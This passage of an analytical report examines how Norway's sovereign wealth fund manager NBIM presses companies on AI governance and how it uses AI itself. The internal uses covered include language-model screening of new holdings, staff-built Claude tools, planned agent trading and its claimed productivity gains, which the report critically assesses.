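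Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warned that the changes could greatly weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency. It called them potentially the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years. For technology companies, losing transparency may matter more than losing exclusions that Norges Bank was unlikely to make anyway. A published Council recommendation would at least set out what a company had done wrong, which NBIM's standard voting reasons do not.

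### Does the pressure work?

There is some evidence that NBIM influences other shareholders. It publishes its votes before each meeting, and research on votes announced in advance found that they increase dissent by about 3 percentage points. That is a large effect for one investor, but it rarely changes the outcome. At Alphabet, Proposal 11 received about 6% of the vote, so 3 points would be half of its support, and it was still about 44 points short of a majority.

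NBIM argues that a failed proposal can still prompt a board to act if a large minority votes for it. Support from a quarter of Microsoft's shareholders is harder to dismiss than support from 6 percent of Alphabet's. The clearest change at Alphabet was the new Risk and Compliance Committee, but the board created it eight months before the 2026 meeting, in response to a proposal that NBIM voted against.

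The best evidence on meetings comes from NBIM's own study of climate targets. NBIM compared 59 companies that it had pressed to set net zero targets with companies it had not pressed. Some of the comparison companies matched the 59 in industry, size and emissions, and others were high emitters that had narrowly missed NBIM's threshold for a dialogue. Between 2021 and 2025, 17 percent of the companies NBIM had pressed adopted science-based targets. NBIM reports lower rates in every comparison group and suggests that its engagement can play a role.

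This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 17 percent represents only ten of 59 companies. Most comparison groups reached between 2 and 7 percent, but one reached 16 percent, and the gap between 16 and 17 percent is less than one company. NBIM also chose which companies to press and may have picked some that were already likely to move.

Climate is also much easier to study. A company either has a science-based target or it doesn't, and NBIM has asked for such targets in an expectation document. NBIM has not settled on anything comparable for AI. It could check whether a company has published an AI policy approved by its board, but 15 companies would still be too few to show an effect. If talking to NBIM raised the share with such a policy from 7 to 17 percent, the same gap that the climate study found for one of its comparison groups, the number among 15 companies would rise from one to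 two or three, which could easily be chance. The largest AI developers also have hardly any peers that NBIM could leave alone for comparison, since the fund owns nearly all of the listed ones and has strong reason to talk to them.

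## How NBIM uses AI, and Tangen's case for making it compulsory

NBIM has pushed AI on its own staff much harder than it has pressed companies to use AI responsibly. The groundwork began before that push, when NBIM moved its computer systems to the cloud in 2018. It then spent years cleaning and structuring its data, as Tangen told the Storting in May 2026, because a language model can't reliably answer questions about the fund's trades if the records are scattered and inconsistent.

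Tangen began pressing employees to use AI in 2022, according to Argaam's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO* (2025). By June 2023 he was giving other executives the same advice, telling Fortune (2023) that "you need to force yourself" to use it. Around that time he set NBIM a goal of raising productivity by 20 percent, according to *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026).

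NBIM started by giving everyone coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor so that they could find the easy gains themselves. Dedicated teams then took on harder projects. Training included compulsory 30-minute modules and a hackathon in which small groups from every office used AI to solve set tasks, according to *Attacking on all sides*, an account of NBIM's event at Arendal Week in August 2025.

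NBIM also trained 40 employees as "AI ambassadors". They keep their ordinary jobs, for example in the legal department, and look for ways to use AI there. A central team of engineers maintains a common platform on which other staff can build tools. The engineers also join business units for the most important projects.

Tangen then made AI use compulsory. "If you don't use it, you will never be promoted," he told Bloomberg in May 2025, as quoted in Novyny.LIVE's *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*. He added that people who didn't use it wouldn't get a job at NBIM either. Thomas Larsen, who manages NBIM's external strategies, recalled Tangen telling a staff meeting to "get on board or find a new place to work", according to *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*. A year after the Bloomberg interview, Tangen told the Storting that all 680 employees used AI daily.

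### Tangen's argument to companies and to Norway

At Arendal, Tangen argued that companies not involved in AI now will fall behind and never recover. Cyprus Mail reported that he has also called firms that fail to adopt it "complete morons". In the Storting, he called AI the most important development in the world today and said that Norway had not truly taken in what it means.

The claim that latecomers can never catch up is probably too strong. According to King, Oscar Hjelde, one of NBIM's AI engineers, describes the models as a commodity and thinks the advantage comes from a firm's own business context. A company that starts in 2027 can rent the same model as NBIM on its first day, and that model will probably be better than the one NBIM started with, but the company won't have spent eight years working on its data, as NBIM has. Tangen's warning is therefore more convincing as an argument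 for sorting out records early than for buying AI early.

Tangen argues for compulsion because people dislike change, and the people who resist are the ones who most need a push. He estimated that 10 to 20 percent of staff had resisted at first. Learning a new tool makes most people slower for a while, so some would never start without pressure. The drawback is that a rule requiring AI use doesn't distinguish between good and pointless uses, so an analyst who works better without a chatbot still has a reason to open one every day.

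Tangen combines this pressure with a promise about jobs. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that he did not expect headcount to grow further (Fortune, 2025). NBIM had grown from 572 people in 2022 to 676 at the end of 2024, and has stayed near that level since. He also said that AI would remove the need for new climate specialists (Bloomberg, *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires*, 2025). But he is not planning layoffs. In an April 2026 interview, he warned that companies that use AI only to cut costs will provoke a backlash, because employees "don't particularly want to make themselves unemployed" (RTÉ, *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks*).

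Tangen wants companies to aim for higher sales, efficiency and market share instead. This is sensible advice for one company, but the companies in an industry can't all gain market share at once. If every bank becomes 20 percent more productive and customers want no more banking than before, the banks will need fewer people. The fund also gains little when one company it owns takes customers from another. Tangen's hope that AI will "lift everybody up" depends on total output growing, which no single chief executive controls. NBIM can promise stable employment more easily than most companies because it has no customers to lose.

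### How the screening works

NBIM's best documented use of AI is checking companies the fund has just invested in. The fund follows an index whose membership changes four times a year, so it regularly buys shares in small companies that hardly anyone at NBIM knows. Staff already assess companies before they enter the index. In 2025 NBIM added a check by large language models on the day a company enters the portfolio.

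The process runs in this order:

1. The fund buys shares in a company it did not own before.
2. The models search public information about it, including sources that commercial data vendors usually miss.
3. If they find signs of a problem such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, they search further and write a summary.
4. Within 24 hours of the purchase, NBIM's staff receive the warning.
5. A person reviews the information and judges whether it matters financially. Only then does NBIM decide whether to keep the shares, talk to the company or sell.

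NBIM finds this most useful for smaller companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may be reported only in a local newspaper in the local language. Hjelde described a related system, nicknamed the "bad apples project", that screens all 7,000 or so companies in the portfolio. It searches vendor data, news, government filings and local media for risks, including supply-chain disruption and reputational damage, and passes them to analysts.

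NBIM says that "in multiple instances" it sold its shares in a company before the market reacted to the risk. It does not say how many times, name the companies or give the losses it avoided. Its description of the screening also omits the number of false alarms and missed cases. Together, all risk-based divestments reduced the return on the fund's shares by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, although they have added about NOK 12 billion since 2012. One year is too short to judge such sales, and NBIM does not give separate figures for those that began with an AI warning.

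Human review also protects the fund against false warnings, but not against fraud that the models miss. Suppose the fund buys 510 new companies in a year, and ten of them are hiding serious fraud. If the models catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5 percent of the 500 honest companies, staff receive 34 warnings, of which 25 are false. A careful reviewer can dismiss those 25 but will never see the tenth fraud, because the models did not flag it. To find out how often this happens, NBIM would have to check a sample of the companies that the models had cleared.

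### The tools that staff build

About half of NBIM's employees write their own AI tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions but with humans in control* (2026). Many are not programmers. An employee describes the task in ordinary language, Claude writes the code, and the employee tests it and asks for changes. At least two people must then check all code manually, according to Novyny.LIVE.

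Larsen's own use of AI shows why NBIM's data matters so much. His group invests through outside managers, and NBIM has connected Claude to a database of every manager's daily trades since 1998. When a manager sends Larsen a snapshot of a portfolio, he gives it to Claude and can see what all his other portfolios in the same market did at the time.

One AI tool drafts agendas for meetings with companies, using investment papers, notes of earlier meetings and recent news. Managers typically spend three hours preparing for each of about 3,200 meetings a year, and the tool saves them a significant part of that time. Other employees use AI to rehearse contract negotiations. NBIM also has a system that analyses portfolio managers' trades for habits that cost money. It advises managers who time their trades well to "swing bigger", and those who tend to lose money when they trade to do the opposite.

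Larsen now gives AI the tasks that his managers gave him when he joined as an analyst 12 years ago. It answers at two in the morning, but he worries that he is "at risk of destroying my own pipeline of talent", because junior analysts learn by doing this work and getting some of it wrong. Any harm to their training would not show up in productivity figures for years.

### Letting AI make investment decisions

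In the 2025 Bloomberg interview, Tangen said that humans always do the fund's independent trading and that he didn't see this changing. By March 2026, however, Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, was saying that the fund would at some stage trust AI agents with some decisions while "we just monitor what it does", as Cyprus Mail reported. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps on its own. Fund officials said that the fund would not hand decisions to agents yet because the tools still make errors.

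Today, if Claude misreads a company's accounts, a portfolio manager has a chance to notice before the fund trades. Under Kirkeberg's plan, the agent could trade first, so the person watching would have to notice the mistake afterwards and the fund would have to pay to reverse the trade. Kirkeberg spoke of limited decisions, so the first losses would probably be small.

NBIM already uses AI to reduce transaction costs by analysing when to trade and when to wait. This is a good place to start, since the fund trades constantly and can quickly compare the price it got with the price it expected. A decision to buy a company and hold it for ten years is much harder to assess. NBIM could have an agent record the decisions it would have made, without acting on them, and compare them with its managers' decisions, but it would still need years of results to tell skill from luck.

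### Is NBIM really 20 percent more productive?

Tangen put the efficiency gain at 15 percent for 2024 and predicted 20 percent for 2025 and another 20 percent for 2026, according to Novyny.LIVE. These figures are probably successive estimates of one total, because Tangen told the Storting in May 2026 that NBIM had reached its target of "over 20 per cent". Separate yearly gains would have made NBIM 38 percent more productive by the end of 2025.

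The figure he gave the Storting came from an internal survey in which employees report on their own use. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool they now use every day. They may count the hour that AI saved on a first draft and forget the half hour they spent correcting it. NBIM's staff also know that their chief executive wants a 20 percent gain and that their promotion depends on using AI, so they have a reason to give high estimates even if the survey is anonymous.

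On Anthropic's sales page *Transform financial services with Claude*, Tangen puts the gain at about 20 percent, "equivalent to 213,000 hours". FinTech Global's *Anthropic unveils Claude's new finance-focused platform* (2025) carried the same quotation in July. Divided among 680 employees, 213,000 hours is about 313 hours each, almost the same as 20 percent of a 1,570-hour working year (314 hours). This suggests that someone at NBIM multiplied the percentage by its staff's total working hours. If so, the hours figure is the same estimate in another unit and adds no evidence.

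Three hours of preparation for each of 3,200 meetings comes to 9,600 hours, if one manager prepares for each. Even if the meeting tool did all of that work, it would save less than 5 percent of the 213,000 hours. The rest would have to come from many other tasks, and Tangen hasn't given a breakdown in his public statements.

Trading costs are better evidence, because they come from records of actual trades. Tangen told the Storting that NBIM had cut them by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, equivalent to NOK 4.8 billion. He described AI as a significant part of a range of measures, so the share of the savings due to AI is unknown. He was less careful in March 2026, when he said that NBIM had invested "millions of crowns" in AI and gained benefits "in the billions". That is plausible if AI produced a large part of the trading savings, but he gave no breakdown or timeframe.

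In 2025 the fund returned 0.28 percentage points less than the index it is measured against, the third year in a row that it fell short. On a fund of NOK 21,000 billion, this is nearly NOK 60 billion, or about twelve times the saving on trading costs. Tangen attributed the three years mainly to real estate, which has done worse than the shares and bonds that NBIM sold to pay for it. He also told the Storting that AI helps staff "make better decisions". The overall return does not yet support this claim, though it could still be true, because office buildings can lose value however well the staff use Claude, and the shortfall might have been larger without AI.

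### NBIM against its own requests

NBIM uses AI to manage other people's money, so an outsider can reasonably apply the tests in its AI view to NBIM itself, even though the view is addressed to companies and NBIM is not a listed company.

On paper, NBIM does well on human review. It says it always reviews the models' findings before making an investment or risk decision. Its officials also admit publicly that the tools make mistakes, though they have given no error rate.

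NBIM asks companies to have an AI policy overseen by their board. In NBIM's own case, that oversight would fall to the executive board of Norges Bank, but Tangen did not mention such a policy when he described NBIM's use of AI to the Storting. According to reports of the Bloomberg interview, one of NBIM's rules is that confidential information and personal data must not go into the models. The rule must be narrower than it sounds, since NBIM has connected Claude to its managers' daily trades, which are not public. Anthropic says it does not train its models on commercial customers' data by default, which lowers the risk but doesn't show what NBIM counts as confidential.

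An external auditor verifies the information about responsible investment in Norges Bank's annual report, but this would not reveal how many frauds the models miss. NBIM's description of the screening does not mention an outside test of the models.

NBIM pays more attention to security. Tangen told the Storting that hostile actors use AI too, and that NBIM needs procedures to detect and fix incidents when its defences fail. But NBIM also likes to adopt new tools quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, NBIM made it available to the whole organisation that evening. Hjelde described the setup as secure. Unless NBIM had early access, it had only hours to look for weaknesses in the model itself, even though it tells companies in its AI view to identify risks before something goes wrong.

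Like the bank in the loan example, NBIM relies on a model that another company trained, but it has more leverage than most buyers. Hjelde said NBIM talks regularly to Anthropic and can tell its suppliers what matters most to it. The relationship is close enough that Kirkeberg and a colleague appeared in Anthropic's marketing webinar *Transforming the world's largest sovereign wealth fund with Agentic AI* (2025). NBIM could use that access to ask for the information it wants other companies to have about their AI.

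Switching models would be fairly easy because NBIM's staff can also use OpenAI's. The fund's dependence on its cloud provider is more serious. It uses only Amazon's AWS, for cost and efficiency, and Tangen sees no European alternative at present, RTÉ reported. He and his deputy, Trond Grande, would like other options. Amazon also backs Anthropic, and NBIM, as a shareholder, has to judge how Amazon handles AI. There is no evidence that this overlap affected NBIM's votes against the two AI proposals at Amazon in 2025, but NBIM would probably want a portfolio company to disclose a similar one.

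NBIM falls short most visibly on diverse teams, which it recommends to companies in the AI view. Its central AI group is made up of ten men. Tangen called this "kleint" (awkward) and said skilled women had been very hard to find. When NBIM advertised a post in the group in January 2026, 12 of the 119 applicants were women, 104 were men and three did not state their gender, according to NTB's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

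If every post attracted a similar field of applicants and NBIM chose without regard to gender, ten hires would all be men about a third of the time. The team's makeup therefore doesn't show that NBIM turned good women away. But women make up 35 percent of NBIM's employees, up from 25 percent, so it has managed to recruit them for other work. Kine Dahl, who heads Oda, a Norwegian network for women in technology with almost 13,000 members, said that women often don't apply unless someone encourages them or they can see themselves in the team (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Oda-sjef kritisk til kvinnemangel i Oljefondets KI-team*). Dahl offered to help NBIM find candidates.
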